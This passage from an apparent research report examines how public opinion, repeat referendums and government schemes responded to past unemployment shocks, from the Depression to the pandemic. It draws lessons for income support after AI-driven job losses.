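Support for "more" drops by 38 points when the benefit increase takes effect, although nobody has changed their mind about how large the benefit should be. If a pollster asked about a fixed amount instead, the share wanting at least $450 would rise from 31% to 50% after the layoffs and stay there. Polls that ask whether people want "more" or "less" can therefore miss a real shift in a crisis if the government has already acted.

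Voters can respond like this only if they notice what the government has done, and Wlezien's theory assumes a reasonably well-informed public. The model works less well for issues where people mostly follow their party, or where opinion changes mainly as one generation replaces another.

### The Depression

US unemployment peaked at about 25% in 1933, two years before Gallup began regular polling (Allen 2010, *How a Different America Responded to the Great Depression*). Gallup's early samples were also unrepresentative. In 1936 and 1937, 66% of respondents were men, 98% were white and only 10% were on relief (government cash or public jobs for people in need). Berinsky, Powell and colleagues assembled more than 400 polls from 1936 to 1945 that researchers had barely used for 60 years (*Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*). The interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing random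 samples and could easily miss the poorest people, so the polls may understate support for relief.

In its first poll, in 1935, Gallup asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on relief and recovery. According to PBS, 60% said too much, 31% about right and 9% too little. Three months later, 89% favoured government old-age pensions for the needy.

Americans' answers about relief and pensions are less contradictory than PBS concludes. The government was already spending heavily on relief, while federal old-age pensions had not yet started, so the thermostatic model predicts more demand for pensions than for relief. People also don't expect a 75-year-old to look for work.

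In a Gallup poll from January 1936, more than 80% of respondents favoured a government pension, according to *Jim Kershner's This day in history*, a newspaper's local history column. On average, they thought $60 a month was fair. They overwhelmingly rejected the Townsend plan, which would have paid $200 a month to Americans over 60 who gave up work.

About two-thirds of Americans approved of the new Social Security programme in 1936 and 1937. This figure understates their support because Gallup's questions described the compulsory contributions but not the pensions they would fund. People also wanted the government, by 54% to 34%, to repeat its earlier pattern of spending if another depression came.

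Yet in 1937, with unemployment still at 14%, 53% supported the government's policy of reducing relief spending. Few of them seem to have wanted relief workers dropped before they had found private jobs. No more than 28% thought the government should do this, and 67% accepted that private jobs would be hard to find.

Schickler and Caughey (2011), in *Public Opinion, Organized Labor, and the Limits of New Deal Liberalism, 1936–1945*, found the same mixture in polls from the following years. Most Americans liked the main programmes of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's response to the Depression, but did not press for large additions such as national health insurance. Schickler and Caughey attribute part of the resistance to a broad reaction against trade unions. This fits Allen's figures, which show that a third of Americans sided with the strikers and 41% with the employers during the General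 Motors strike of 1936–37.

These polls can't show how fast opinion moved, because there is no poll from 1929 to compare them with. Support for pensions may have been 40% before the crash, or it may already have been 80%. The polls are better evidence of opinion after several years of very high unemployment, when people wanted to keep social insurance but a majority also wanted to spend less on relief.

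### The 2008 recession

Pew Research Center asked Americans before and after the 2008 crisis whether the government should help more needy people even if it meant going deeper into debt. In 2007, 54% agreed. That fell to 48% in 2009 and 43% in 2012, an average of 2.2 points per year during the worst job market in decades.

The reference to debt may have made the fall steeper, since politicians were arguing about the deficit at the time. But the sociologists Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza, using different questions, also found a sharp drop in support for government social programmes between 2008 and 2010.

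The Russell Sage Foundation lists four explanations to test. Voters might have backed President Obama's measures at first and lost patience as unemployment stayed high and deficits grew. Supporters and opponents of spending might have moved apart and cancelled each other out. People might not have known whom to blame. Or the public might be "broken", no longer able to respond meaningfully to the economy.

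The General Social Survey interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010, which let Brooks and Manza compare changes in people's views with changes in their circumstances. In *A Broken Public?* (2013), they concluded that the economy had little effect on attitudes and partisanship mattered much more. They also found evidence against a thermostatic response, in which Obama's programmes would have driven voters away from government, so this probably wasn't the main cause of the change in attitudes.

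This is consistent with Margalit's finding that Americans who lost their jobs in the same recession became more supportive of welfare. Most people kept their jobs, and a small drop in support among them could outweigh a large rise among the unemployed. If 5% of adults become 20 points more supportive and the other 95% become 2 points less supportive, national support falls by 0.9 points.

Earlier recessions did little to change opinion either. Lane Kenworthy and Lindsay Owens studied 40 years of American polls for a 2011 Russell Sage Foundation book and concluded that recessions don't seem to produce lasting shifts in the attitudes of the population as a whole. A recession could still have a lasting effect on people who were young at the time without moving national opinion much, since each recession adds only a few such people to the electorate.

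In other studies, unemployment did move opinion. Barnes and Troeger (2015) cite Erikson and colleagues, who found that rising unemployment made Americans' views more liberal, and Soroka and Wlezien, who found that it raised British support for spending on education but not on health. Others have argued that downturns push voters to the right. Lindvall traces this view to Alt, who argued in 1979 that economic problems made British voters less altruistic, and to Durr, who argued that Americans become more liberal when the economy grows.

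Layoffs may make people want more help for the unemployed, while a shrinking economy may make them feel less able to pay for it. If the two effects are about equally strong, national opinion will hardly move even though many individuals have changed their minds.

Voters outside the United States also reacted mildly to the 2008 recession. *Mass Politics in Tough Times*, a book on opinion, votes and protest in rich countries after the recession, contrasts this muted response with the 1930s, when socialist, communist and fascist parties gained support across Europe. The 2008 recession was also less severe than the Depression, so it is an imperfect guide to a shock that puts a tenth of workers out of work.

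### The pandemic

The pandemic seemed more likely than any earlier downturn to make more people sympathize with the unemployed. Governments had ordered businesses to close, so it made little sense to blame a waiter for losing his job.

*Why has the COVID-19 pandemic increased support for Universal Basic Income?* (Nettle, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 802 British and American members of an online survey platform on 7 April 2020. Participants rated a basic income from 0 (a bad idea) to 100 (a good idea), and the average was 64 for normal times and 80 for the pandemic and its aftermath. About 72% rated it higher for the pandemic, and 8% rated it lower.

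The 16-point gap was a difference between average ratings, not a rise in the share of people in favour, and the sample did not represent either country. The researchers had no ratings from before the pandemic, so they asked people to imagine how they would feel if it had not happened. Nettle and colleagues note that this could make the gap too small, if the crisis had already made people keener on basic income in general. It could also make the gap too large, because asking about the same policy twice in a row may encourage people to give two different answers.

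In explaining their views during the pandemic, people cared more about whether the system was simple to run and reduced stress, and less about whether some of the money went to rich or undeserving people. How badly the pandemic had affected their own lives made no clear difference. The experiments with AI also found that views on policy could change without any link to personal hardship.

In May the researchers asked another 400 people to choose between a basic income and an equally expensive scheme with eligibility checks. On a scale where 100 meant a strong preference for the basic income, the average was 60 for normal times and 70 for the pandemic. Participants who thought desperate people couldn't wait for paperwork leaned further towards the basic income. So did those who thought the pandemic had caused more stress among people who had not previously needed welfare.

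The extra support weakened over the summer but did not disappear. When the researchers repeated both exercises in Britain in September 2020, the gap was 10 points for basic income on its own and 6 points for the choice between schemes. Measured in standard deviations, the British effect on support for basic income had shrunk by 38% in five months, while the pandemic was still under way.

Attitudes to existing benefits changed much less. In *Welfare attitudes in a crisis*, de Vries, Baumberg Geiger and colleagues (2023) used YouGov polls in which British adults answered the same questions about every eight weeks from June 2019 to July 2022. Before the pandemic, 17.6% thought benefits were too high. The share fell by 2.8 points in the first wave, rose by 2.4 points that summer and fell by 2.1 points in the second wave. Over the whole period it fell by 2.0 points, about 1 point a year.

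British opinion had moved faster before the pandemic. The share of people who thought benefits were too high was 37.3% in April 2013 and fell by almost 20 points over the next six or seven years, or about 3 points per year. The government cut many working-age benefits in that period, and the thermostatic model predicts that fewer people will call benefits too high after cuts. Unemployment also fell, among other changes, so the cuts may explain only part of the shift.

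de Vries and colleagues also reviewed seven other studies from Europe, none of which found a general move towards more generous attitudes. Support for higher unemployment benefits rose slightly in Sweden but not in Germany or Spain, and Dutch support for state action to prevent poverty declined between 2017 and May 2020. Zola's later German panel, which did find more support for protecting the unemployed, is an exception. Most of the seven studies compared only one date before the pandemic with one date during it, and could have missed a rise that lasted a few months.

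Even a lasting rise in support for basic income might not have given politicians much reason to introduce it. Weisstanner (2022), in *COVID-19 and welfare state support*, compared data from 21 European democracies before the pandemic with British data collected during it. He argues that supporters of basic income want it for conflicting reasons and disagree about the existing welfare state. Some may want to add it to current benefits, for example, while others want it to replace them. Fewer people may therefore support any particular bill than support the idea. People also continued to prefer existing benefits to an untested policy.

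### Why opinion moved so little, and whether AI would be different

Worry about public debt competes with worry about unemployment. In November 1936, 65% of Americans said the new administration needed to balance the budget. Crowley (2016), in *Austere Publics*, found that between 2009 and 2012 the deficit, though shrinking, displaced unemployment among Americans' leading concerns. Worry about the deficit evidently depends on more than its size, probably including what politicians choose to talk about.

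AI could make income support easier to afford. If it raises productivity by 15%, as in Goldman's estimate, the government could tax the extra output. But it would have to tax profits more, because people who lose their wages stop paying tax on them. Americans already favour making AI companies pay, so debt might not become an issue for a while. Crowley's finding suggests that healthier public finances alone would not be enough.

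Partisanship may be a smaller obstacle at first. Americans in both parties want more regulation of AI, and by late 2025 party leaders in the United States, Germany and Italy had said little about automation. That could change as soon as a president proposes a specific benefit. Voters with no firm view on income support for displaced programmers might turn against it because a president from the other party proposed it.

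Using polls from 1936 to 1952, Caughey, Dougal and Schickler (2020) found in *Policy and Performance in the New Deal Realignment* that Republican voters who became Democrats were much more supportive of the New Deal than those who stayed. This suggests that some voters changed parties to match their views on policy. If AI layoffs had the same effect, they could change who wins elections even if national support for redistribution stayed flat.

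Under the thermostatic explanation, a government that quickly pays generous benefits may see support for "more" fall, as in the $500 benefit example, but by then the unemployed have their money. If a government does little, people still get less help than they want, so support for more should last. The danger is a temporary scheme that ends before people find work, because politicians could cite polls taken while it was running as a reason not to extend it.

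How much people blamed the unemployed for losing their jobs best explains the British pandemic results. In spring 2021, de Vries and colleagues asked about 3,500 people to compare those who claimed benefits during the pandemic with those who claimed before it. Half thought the pandemic claimants were more likely to be in genuine need, and 7% thought they were less likely to be. About 5% said half or more of the people who lost jobs during the pandemic were to blame for losing them, compared with 21% for people who lost jobs earlier.

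Sympathy for people who began claiming benefits during the pandemic did not extend to earlier claimants. People's views on whether benefits were too high depended much more on how they saw earlier claimants than on how they saw pandemic claimants. De Vries and colleagues call this "COVID exceptionalism". Respondents often described the new claimants as working people who had been unlucky, and the earlier ones as people who did not want to work. YouGov found more support for increasing benefits when the question presented the increase as a response to COVID.

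Displaced professionals could receive the same treatment. An accountant with twenty years of experience looks much more like the "working people" of the pandemic than like the claimants whom voters distrust. Voters might quickly accept a special payment for workers replaced by AI and still oppose higher benefits for everyone else. Such a payment would not help a café worker who loses her job because the accountants have stopped buying lunch, unless it also covered indirect losses.

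Nettle and colleagues draw a more hopeful comparison between the pandemic and automation. Supporters of basic income expect automation to make more and more people insecure through no fault of their own, and they suggest that the pandemic may have speeded up this process in people's minds. When almost anyone could need help, paying everyone seems more reasonable. In Nettle and colleagues' data, the increase in support had shrunk by about a third after five months, so it might not have lasted without a continuing threat. The threat from AI could last much longer than the first lockdown did.

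People may still blame someone for being unemployed even when the job loss has a visible cause. de Vries and colleagues also asked people about an imaginary claimant who had been out of work for three months. When the story was set during the pandemic, 78% said the claimant was not at all to blame, compared with 59% when it was set a year earlier. But telling people that the claimant's company had gone bust made no clear difference, even though an employee is hardly to blame for that either.

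The timing and scale of AI layoffs could therefore matter as much as their cause. Voters may see a shared disaster, as they did in 2020, if millions of people lose their jobs within a few months. If companies instead cut a few hundred jobs at a time over several years, each layoff may look more like the bankruptcy in John's story.

Sympathy may also wear off the longer people are unemployed. Only about 5% of respondents thought that half or more of the people who lost their jobs in the pandemic were to blame for losing them, but 14% thought that half or more of those who could not find new jobs were to blame for that. For people who were already out of work before the pandemic, the figure was 32%. Many of the first people AI keeps out of work may be graduates who have never been hired. They have no redundancy letter to show that AI is the cause, and voters will judge them mainly on why they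 haven't found a job.

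## How votes changed when similar proposals went to the ballot again

Support for social insurance in Switzerland grew by 2 to 3 percentage points a year between repeat votes. In California, support for a pension plan fell by 11 points in one year. Campaigners changed their proposals and faced new opponents between votes, so these figures don't measure changes of mind alone. Voters in Switzerland, Oregon and Hamburg have rejected basic income by wide margins, even when companies would have paid for it.

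### What a second vote adds

A repeat referendum, in which the same electorate votes again on a similar proposal, shows how support has changed when voting for the proposal might cost people money and opponents have had months to tell them so. People who told pollsters their views after 2008 or during the pandemic did not have to pay anything as a result of their answers.

A repeat proposal is rarely identical to the original, because campaigners drop whatever lost them votes last time. A higher yes share may mean that voters have come to like the idea, or that the new version costs less. Different people may also vote, so the result can change even if nobody's opinion has.

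Campaigners also choose which proposals to try again, and they stop once they win. Suppose support for a proposal averages 45% and never grows, but results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points because of luck and differences between versions. The proposal would pass about one time in six. Winning results would average about 53% and losing ones about 44%, so comparing a defeat with the eventual victory would suggest a rise of 9 points. Proposals that lose badly may never return to the ballot, which leaves them out of the comparison.

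The table gives the change since the previous vote on each proposal.

| Proposal | Date | Yes share | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss maternity insurance | December 1984 | 15.8% | |
| | December 1987 | 28.7% | +4.3 |
| | June 1999 | 39.0% | +0.9 |
| | September 2004 | 55.5% | +3.1 |
| Swiss old-age insurance law | December 1931 | 39.7% | |
| | July 1947 | 80.0% | +2.6 |
| Swiss pension increase | September 2016 | 40.6% | |
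| | March 2024 | 58.2% | +2.4 |
| California's "Ham and Eggs" pension | November 1938 | 45.0% | |
| | November 1939 | 33.9% | −11 |

Support for maternity insurance rose by an average of 2.0 points per year over the whole period, almost twice the 1.1 points per year of a typical steady trend in American polls. But most of the gains came when the proposal changed.

### Maternity insurance: a smaller offer wins

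Swiss citizens can collect signatures to propose a constitutional amendment or to force a vote on a law that parliament has passed. In 1945, when only men could vote, 76.3% of voters approved an amendment requiring the government to create maternity insurance. Gerber (2021) recounts in *Die Geschichte einer Zangengeburt* that almost 60 years passed before voters accepted an actual scheme.

The 1984 proposal offered at least 16 weeks of maternity leave on full pay, followed by nine months of paid parental leave. Only the left and the trade unions supported it, and even the Greens opposed it. According to Rielle (2010), in *Der erste konkrete Vorschlag für eine Mutterschaftsversicherung*, the parental leave was the main reason people voted no. The 15.8% yes vote is therefore a poor guide to how many would have accepted shorter leave.

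In 1987, Parliament put a maternity benefit of 16 weeks at 75% of pay in the same law as a reform of health insurance. The trade association, which represents small businesses, campaigned against the cost of the benefit. A group of doctors and private hospitals did not object to the benefit but wanted to stop the health reform. In *Das Fuder überladen* (2010), Rielle attributes the law's defeat partly to the combined no votes of people who opposed the benefit and people who opposed the health reform. If 60% of voters had liked each half of the law, and their views on the two halves had been unrelated, only 36% would have liked both.

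All the large parties recommended a yes vote in 1987, but most supporters of the centre-right parties voted no. Politicians can agree on a compromise that includes something each side dislikes, but their voters may judge it only by the part they dislike.

The votes of 1999 and 2004 make the best comparison, because both proposals offered employed mothers 14 weeks at 80% of their pay. The yes vote rose from 39.0% to 55.5%.

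In 1999 the law also promised a basic payment to mothers without a job. The money would come at first from the surplus in the fund that replaced the wages of men doing military service. Later the government would need to raise value-added tax (VAT), which the country would vote on separately. Opponents objected to creating a new branch of social insurance before securing the money for it, as Rielle explains in *«Nein, nein und nochmals nein!»* (2010). They also complained that the law would pay mothers who had no wages to lose.

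For the 2004 law, parliament dropped the VAT increase and the payment to mothers without a job. The soldiers' fund had enough reserves to cover the extra cost for two or three years, after which employers and employees would each pay another 0.1% of wages. Women had always contributed to this fund, so supporters could present the benefit as something women had already paid for. The same law also raised the allowance for men doing military service.

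The opposition had also changed. Pierre Triponez, the director of the trade association, had led the campaign against the 1999 law, but two years later he introduced the new proposal with members of parliament from the other governing parties. Many employers were already paying wages to women on maternity leave, and the insurance would take over some of that cost. According to *Im vierten Anlauf* (Rielle 2010), the remaining opponents called the new law unfair for leaving out mothers without jobs, although they had attacked the 1999 law for including them.

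Support in German-speaking Switzerland rose from 29% to 49% between the two votes, an increase of almost 4 points per year. The French- and Italian-speaking regions voted yes both times.

Younger voters replacing older ones can't explain much of this. Most voters under 40 were already in favour in 1999. But if newcomers replaced 7% of the electorate over the next five years, and were 30 points more supportive than the people they replaced, that would account for only about 2 of the 16.5 points. The redesign and the split among employers are better explanations, though attitudes to working mothers were probably changing too.

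A similar design for AI layoffs would be a longer unemployment benefit, paid from an existing insurance fund to people who have contributed to it. It would be easier to pass than a new payment to everyone, but it would leave out graduates who haven't found work, much as the 2004 law left out mothers without a job.

### Old-age insurance: defeat in a crisis

Of these cases, the Swiss vote of 1931 came closest to being held during a wave of job losses, and voters rejected the proposal.

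In December 1925, 65.4% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on old-age insurance, according to Swissvotes' *Bundesbeschluss betreffend die Alters-, Hinterlassenen- und Invalidenversicherung*, a page in a database of Swiss referendums. Exactly six years later, only 39.7% supported the law that would have put it into practice. Support fell by almost 26 points partly because people were now voting on a specific scheme with premiums rather than a general aim.

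The premiums were small, at 18 francs a year for a man and 12 for a woman, plus 15 from the employer. The pension was also small, at 200 francs a year, with supplements for people in need. Communists called the law "beggars' soup", while conservatives called it state socialism. Every large party officially supported it, but it lost votes among people who thought it cost too much or paid too little.

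The world economic crisis reached Switzerland a few weeks before the vote. Bolliger (2010), in *«Bettelsuppe» oder Staatssozialismus?*, concludes that the crisis helped the opponents. They argued that employers and workers could not afford the premiums in a slump, and that the tobacco and alcohol taxes meant to pay for the rest would bring in less. During the campaign, a member of the government announced pay cuts for federal staff, which implied that the state had no money to spare. A few days before the vote, opponents also submitted a cheaper alternative, which would have spent 25 million francs a year on help for old people, widows and orphans until an insurance scheme existed.

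Politicians then dropped the subject for most of the 1930s. When it returned to the ballot in July 1947, the yes share had doubled to 80.0%. Turnout was 79.7%, close to the 78.1% in 1931, so higher turnout can't explain the rise.

In *Ja zur AHV*, Bolliger (2010) points to the healthier economy and to a wartime scheme that had replaced the wages of men called up for service. The old-age insurance took over the scheme's offices and contribution system and used part of its surplus, which let the government abandon an unpopular inheritance tax. Contributions also became a percentage of income instead of a flat sum, and people who paid more would get a larger pension, up to a limit.

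Workers wanted the pension, while farmers and small businesses wanted a set of economic amendments to the constitution. The government also chose to hold both votes on the same day, which gave each side a reason to support the other's proposal. Voters who disliked one proposal could still reject it without voting against both, which the 1987 package did not allow.

If an AI shock came with a recession, payroll tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits, and opponents could repeat the arguments made in 1931. Their case would be weaker if output kept growing while employment fell.

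### A larger pension: the same idea after inflation

In 2016, Swiss trade unions proposed raising all state pensions by 10%. As Burger (2019) reports in *Die Mehrheit will keine 10-prozentige Erhöhung der AHV-Renten*, 59.4% of voters rejected the proposal, mainly because they doubted the country could fund it. The government put the cost at about 4 billion francs. Most older voters also opposed it, though by a smaller margin than younger ones.

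In *Zusammenfassung der VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 25. September 2016*, Milic and Kübler (2016) found after the vote that even then there was much sympathy for the proposal's central aim. People who liked the aim voted against the proposal because of the money, contrary to premise 6.

In March 2024 the unions put another proposal to the vote, a 13th monthly pension payment each year. It amounted to an increase of 8.3%, only slightly less than the one voters had rejected, as SwissCommunity's *Green light for the 13th state pension payment* points out. This time 58.2% voted yes.

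The cost of living had risen between the votes. gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2024* (2024) reports a survey of 3,277 eligible voters after the vote, in which a clear majority agreed that rising prices made higher pensions necessary. Swissinfo's *Five key takeaways from Switzerland’s pension votes* adds that the proposal was easy to understand and appealed to conservatives who thought a state that could spend billions on development aid and refugees could also help its own pensioners. Opponents lost despite spending 3.56 million francs, more than twice as much as the unions and their allies.

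Inflation may have raised support quickly after years of little change. In that case, the average of 2.4 points per year would be too high for the earlier years and far too low for the months when prices rose.

The vote only partly tests whether support lasts when people know what they will have to pay, because the text did not say how to fund the payment. During the campaign, opponents called the funding unsound and warned of higher taxes and social security contributions, but the ballot did not ask voters to approve an increase in either. After the proposal passed, the debate was mainly about how to fund it, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik*. On the same day, 74.7% of voters rejected a gradual rise in the retirement age, which would have saved the pension system money.

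Leaving the funding for later does not always work. In 1999, opponents of maternity insurance argued mainly that its funding had not been settled. Pensions may be different because people trust a scheme that has paid out since 1948, or because voters who feel poorer care less about public finances.

Turnout also rose, from 43.1% to about 58%, and that makes the change in opinion harder to measure. Out of every 100 people who could vote, the numbers were roughly these:

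| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 17 | 34 |
| Voted no | 26 | 24 |
| Did not vote | 57 | 42 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the number of yes votes doubled, while the number of no votes hardly changed. Almost the whole rise could have come from people who had not voted in 2016. Surely some no voters switched to yes and others stopped voting, but the results alone can't show how many. Turnout was especially high among older people in 2024, and people in their sixties were among the strongest supporters.

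Pensioners are numerous and vote regularly, and nearly everyone else expects to become one. Supporters of help for displaced workers would have a harder time getting a similar bloc to the polls, because unemployed people are fewer, and in Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers who got bad news about automation became less interested in voting.

### "Ham and Eggs": a close defeat, then a heavy one

Late in the Depression, a Californian movement nicknamed "Ham and Eggs" wanted the state to pay $30 a week to residents aged 50 and over who were neither employers nor employees. The state would pay in warrants, scrip that people could spend or use to pay state taxes. According to *Retirement Life Payments* (1938), the record of the measure, holders would have to attach stamps to each warrant every week, and the state would then exchange it for cash once a year.

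The first version lost by 1,398,999 votes to 1,143,670. The close result encouraged the movement to try again, and it gathered more than a million signatures for a special election the following November. The second version lost by almost two to one.

Yes votes fell by about 150,000 (13%), while no votes rose by about 535,000 (38%). Most of the drop in the yes share therefore came from extra no votes, whether from former supporters or from people who had not voted on the plan in 1938.

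The movement had expanded its proposal. According to *Retirement Warrants* (1939), the new version added a 3% tax on gross income and a state bank that would hold all public money and start with $20 million of borrowed capital. It also barred the courts from interfering with the plan's administration. Voters who doubted the pension now had several more reasons to vote against it. The Swiss supporters of maternity insurance instead removed the parts that had lost them votes.

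The near miss also alarmed opponents. Nelson (1992), in a history of the San Diego campaign, reports that the plan won the county by 47,411 votes to 44,521 in 1938. The next year, businessmen, bankers, politicians and some labour leaders joined forces against it. The local Chamber of Commerce set up a committee that raised money for radio programmes, registered voters and organised precinct by precinct. Both main daily newspapers campaigned against the plan.

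Supporters also hurt their own campaign. Their newspaper printed lists of hostile merchants and told readers to treat them as enemies. The campaign's local leader talked of sending squads to close polling stations if they saw irregularities. Opponents emphasized the personal histories of the movement's leaders in Los Angeles.

Nelson's account covers one county, so it can't show how much of the 11-point fall came from the new design and how much from the stronger opposition. It suggests that a narrow defeat can be a poor sign for the next attempt, because opponents, who may have more money than the supporters, learn from it that they could lose.

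### Basic income's record

No large electorate has voted twice on comparable basic income proposals, so there are no repeat results from which to measure how fast support changes. In June 2016, about 23% of Swiss voters supported a constitutional amendment to introduce a basic income. The text left the amount to parliament, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults. In 2021, supporters began collecting signatures for a second national vote, but they gathered fewer than the 100,000 they needed.

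Three months after the 2016 vote, the 10% pension increase won 40.6% of the vote from the same electorate. Both proposals were expensive and both lost, but the pension increase, which added money to a familiar scheme, did much better. This is consistent with Weisstanner's finding that during the pandemic people preferred existing benefits to an untested policy.

In November 2024, more than three-quarters of Oregon voters rejected Measure 118, which would have taxed large corporations' sales in the state and divided the money equally among residents, at about $1,600 a year each. Opponents had warned that companies would raise their prices.

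The Oregon result matters for AI because the proposal resembled one that polls well. In the Data for Progress poll, 59% of American voters supported a UBI funded by a tax on AI companies. Support in Oregon was more than 30 points lower, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of a campaign, because Oregon is one state, it voted two years before the poll, and its tax would have fallen on shops as well as technology firms. The payment of $1,600 a year would also have replaced very little of a lost wage. Even so, the Oregon result is a reason not to treat the 59% as a forecast of a vote.

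In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a much smaller proposal, a basic income pilot. Statistikamt Nord's *Volksentscheide und Referenden in Hamburg seit 1998* reports 37.3% in favour on a turnout of 43.7%. On the same day, 53.2% approved a climate initiative, so voters weren't against change in general. The pilot also missed the city's other requirement, that at least a fifth of eligible voters vote yes. Only about 16% did (0.437 × 0.373).

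The difference between 23% in Switzerland and 37% in Hamburg does not mean that support grew by 1.5 points per year. A trial commits a city to far less than a constitutional amendment commits a country, and a big German city is probably more open to the idea than Switzerland as a whole.

"Ham and Eggs" came closer to a majority in 1938 than any of these. It offered regular cash only to people aged 50 or over who were not working, and it went to the ballot when many older Californians were destitute. A payment may win more votes if it is limited to people whom voters see as unable to find work than if it is universal.

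### Taxes on high incomes and on wealth

A tax on the rich is often the most popular way to fund income support. Voters have approved some of these taxes and rejected others, sometimes in the same state on the same day.

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mainly for health care. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*).

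Yet the same voters made a tax on high incomes permanent. *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026), Lost Coast Outpost's reprint of a CalMatters article, includes several explanations. Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, says that voters like taxes that somebody else will pay. That fits the income tax, but it applies equally to a tax on billionaires, so it can't explain why only the income tax passed.

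A better explanation is that voters were asked to keep an income tax they already knew, while the wealth tax was untried. Opponents could argue that billionaires would leave the state and stop paying income tax there. The governor, Planned Parenthood and the largest teachers' union, whom Democratic voters usually trust, also opposed the wealth tax.

Money and confusion also affected the vote. Wealthy opponents put two rival measures on the ballot, and one of them, a ban on wealth taxes, passed with 51.3%. The union wants to try again in 2028. It needs only 2.8 more percentage points, or 1.4 per year, but the ban could block a new wealth tax even if most voters support it.

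Massachusetts voters rejected a graduated income tax, in which higher incomes face higher rates, five times between 1962 and 1994. In 2022, 52% of voters approved an extra 4% tax on income above $1 million. The measure raised taxes on very few people and set the revenue aside for education and transport.

In Washington State, support fell instead. About 70% of voters approved a graduated income tax in 1932, in the worst part of the Depression, but the state's supreme court struck it down the following year. Voters then rejected several later attempts. In 2010, when unemployment was again high, a tax on high incomes alone got about 36%. The 1932 vote came less than a year after Swiss voters rejected old-age insurance, so a depression does not push every electorate the same way. Washington's voters also saw the income tax as a way to relieve farmers and homeowners of property tax, which may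 help explain the difference.

### How much support a campaign can remove

Polls showed that support for California's billionaire tax fell 6 points in the last two months, which turned a narrow lead into a defeat. If support grew by 2 points per year, regaining those 6 points would take three years.

The advertising may not have caused all of the change. Voters tend to learn the details of a measure only shortly before the vote, and some who like a slogan would have doubts even without advertising. Politicians and unions that Democrats trust were also speaking out against the tax.

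In Switzerland, support for popular initiatives, the amendments that citizens propose, tends to start high and fall before the vote. This happened even to the 13th pension payment in 2024, according to Swissinfo, but it started with enough support to pass anyway. The majority against maternity insurance in 1987 also formed during the campaign, according to Swissvotes.

Few initiatives have that much support to spare. Of the 230 put to a vote since 1893, 26 (11%) have passed, according to the Swiss Times' *The 13th AHV pension is the 26th popular initiative to be adopted* (2024). Many of the others came from small groups and never had a chance, so that rate isn't a good estimate of a well-supported proposal's chances. Laws that parliament has already passed start from a stronger position, because a majority of politicians have agreed on them.

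A tax on AI companies would probably face a campaign at least as expensive as California's, because it would threaten many of the technology billionaires who provided most of the $378 million there. A benefit funded from existing payroll contributions might provoke less spending, but workers and employers would have to accept the cost.

A proposal's initial lead therefore matters a great deal. If a campaign took 6 points from the Data for Progress results, as in California, both expanded unemployment insurance and UBI would still pass. If it took 12, only expanded unemployment insurance would pass.

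## How long governments took to turn job losses into income support

New income-support schemes have usually taken years to reach people who lost their jobs, and much of the delay came after the law had passed. During the pandemic, governments paid within weeks, mostly by enlarging schemes they already ran. Most of the laws that created new schemes followed recessions and wars. When machines displaced English textile workers in the early nineteenth century, Parliament made relief harder to get.

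### From the shock to the first payment

The seventh premise, that votes and opinion become law and payments, involves a wait for the law and then a wait for the money.

| Scheme | Main cause | Shock begins | Law | First payment | Wait for the law | Wait for the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's New Poor Law | Cost of relief, during mechanisation | About 1811 | 1834 | None (it cut relief) | 23 years | – |
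| German old-age and disability insurance | Industrialisation and fear of socialism | 1873 | 1889 | 1891 | 16 years | 2 years |
| British unemployment insurance | Recession | 1908 | December 1911 | January 1913 | 3 years | 1 year |
| German unemployment assistance | War | November 1918 | 1918 | 1918 | Same year | Same year |
| Wisconsin unemployment insurance | Recession | October 1929 | January 1932 | August 1936 | 2 years | 4½ years |
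| US monthly old-age pensions | Recession | October 1929 | August 1935 | January 1940 | 6 years | 4½ years |
| US pandemic payments | Disease | March 2020 | March 2020 | April 2020 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The shocks are harder to date than the laws. Germany had a financial crash in 1873, for example, but its government had other reasons to act, and there is no single event from which to measure the delay.

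England is the only case in the table where automation was destroying jobs on a large scale. The table dates it from 1811, when workers began breaking textile machines. England already had income support, because parishes had helped the destitute under a Poor Law since 1601. In 1834 Parliament tried to stop parishes from supporting able-bodied people outside the workhouse, and told officials to make life inside the workhouse harder than that of the poorest working labourer.

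Parliament worried mainly about the cost of relief in farming counties, and many northern towns went on helping people in their homes. Most workers could not vote, so the case is weak evidence of how a modern electorate would react. It shows that a government can cut support while machines are replacing workers. Britain did not have unemployment insurance for another 77 years.

In the 1880s Germany became the first country to introduce compulsory social insurance. *The Birth and Growth of the Social-Insurance State* (Cutler and Johnson, 2001) reports that the old-age and disability scheme covered 11.5 million people in 1891, out of a population of 49 million. Germany's early laws covered sickness, accidents, disability and old age but not unemployment, so a healthy 40-year-old weaver who lost his job to a machine could claim nothing under them. Germany introduced unemployment assistance only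 in 1918 and unemployment insurance in 1927, according to *Unemployment insurance in the Global South since 1950* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2021).

Britain's 1911 law covered unemployment, but only for about 2.2 million workers, a tenth of the labour force. They worked in trades such as building and shipbuilding, where employment rose and fell a lot. They could draw benefit for up to 15 weeks a year, which was useful to a shipbuilder waiting for the next order but much less useful to someone whose trade was disappearing.

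### Why Americans waited until 1940

Wisconsin passed the first American unemployment insurance law on 29 January 1932, according to the Social Security Administration's *Chronology*. HistoryNet's *Daily Quiz for September 13, 2018* dates the first cheque, for $15, to 17 August 1936.

The federal law took longer to arrive, and most of the six-year wait came before anyone had begun drafting it. President Roosevelt took office only in March 1933, when unemployment was near its peak, and appointed a committee to draft the law in June 1934. The committee reported on 15 January 1935, and its bill reached Congress two days later, according to a Social Security Administration timeline. Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act on 14 August, so drafting and passing it took 14 months.

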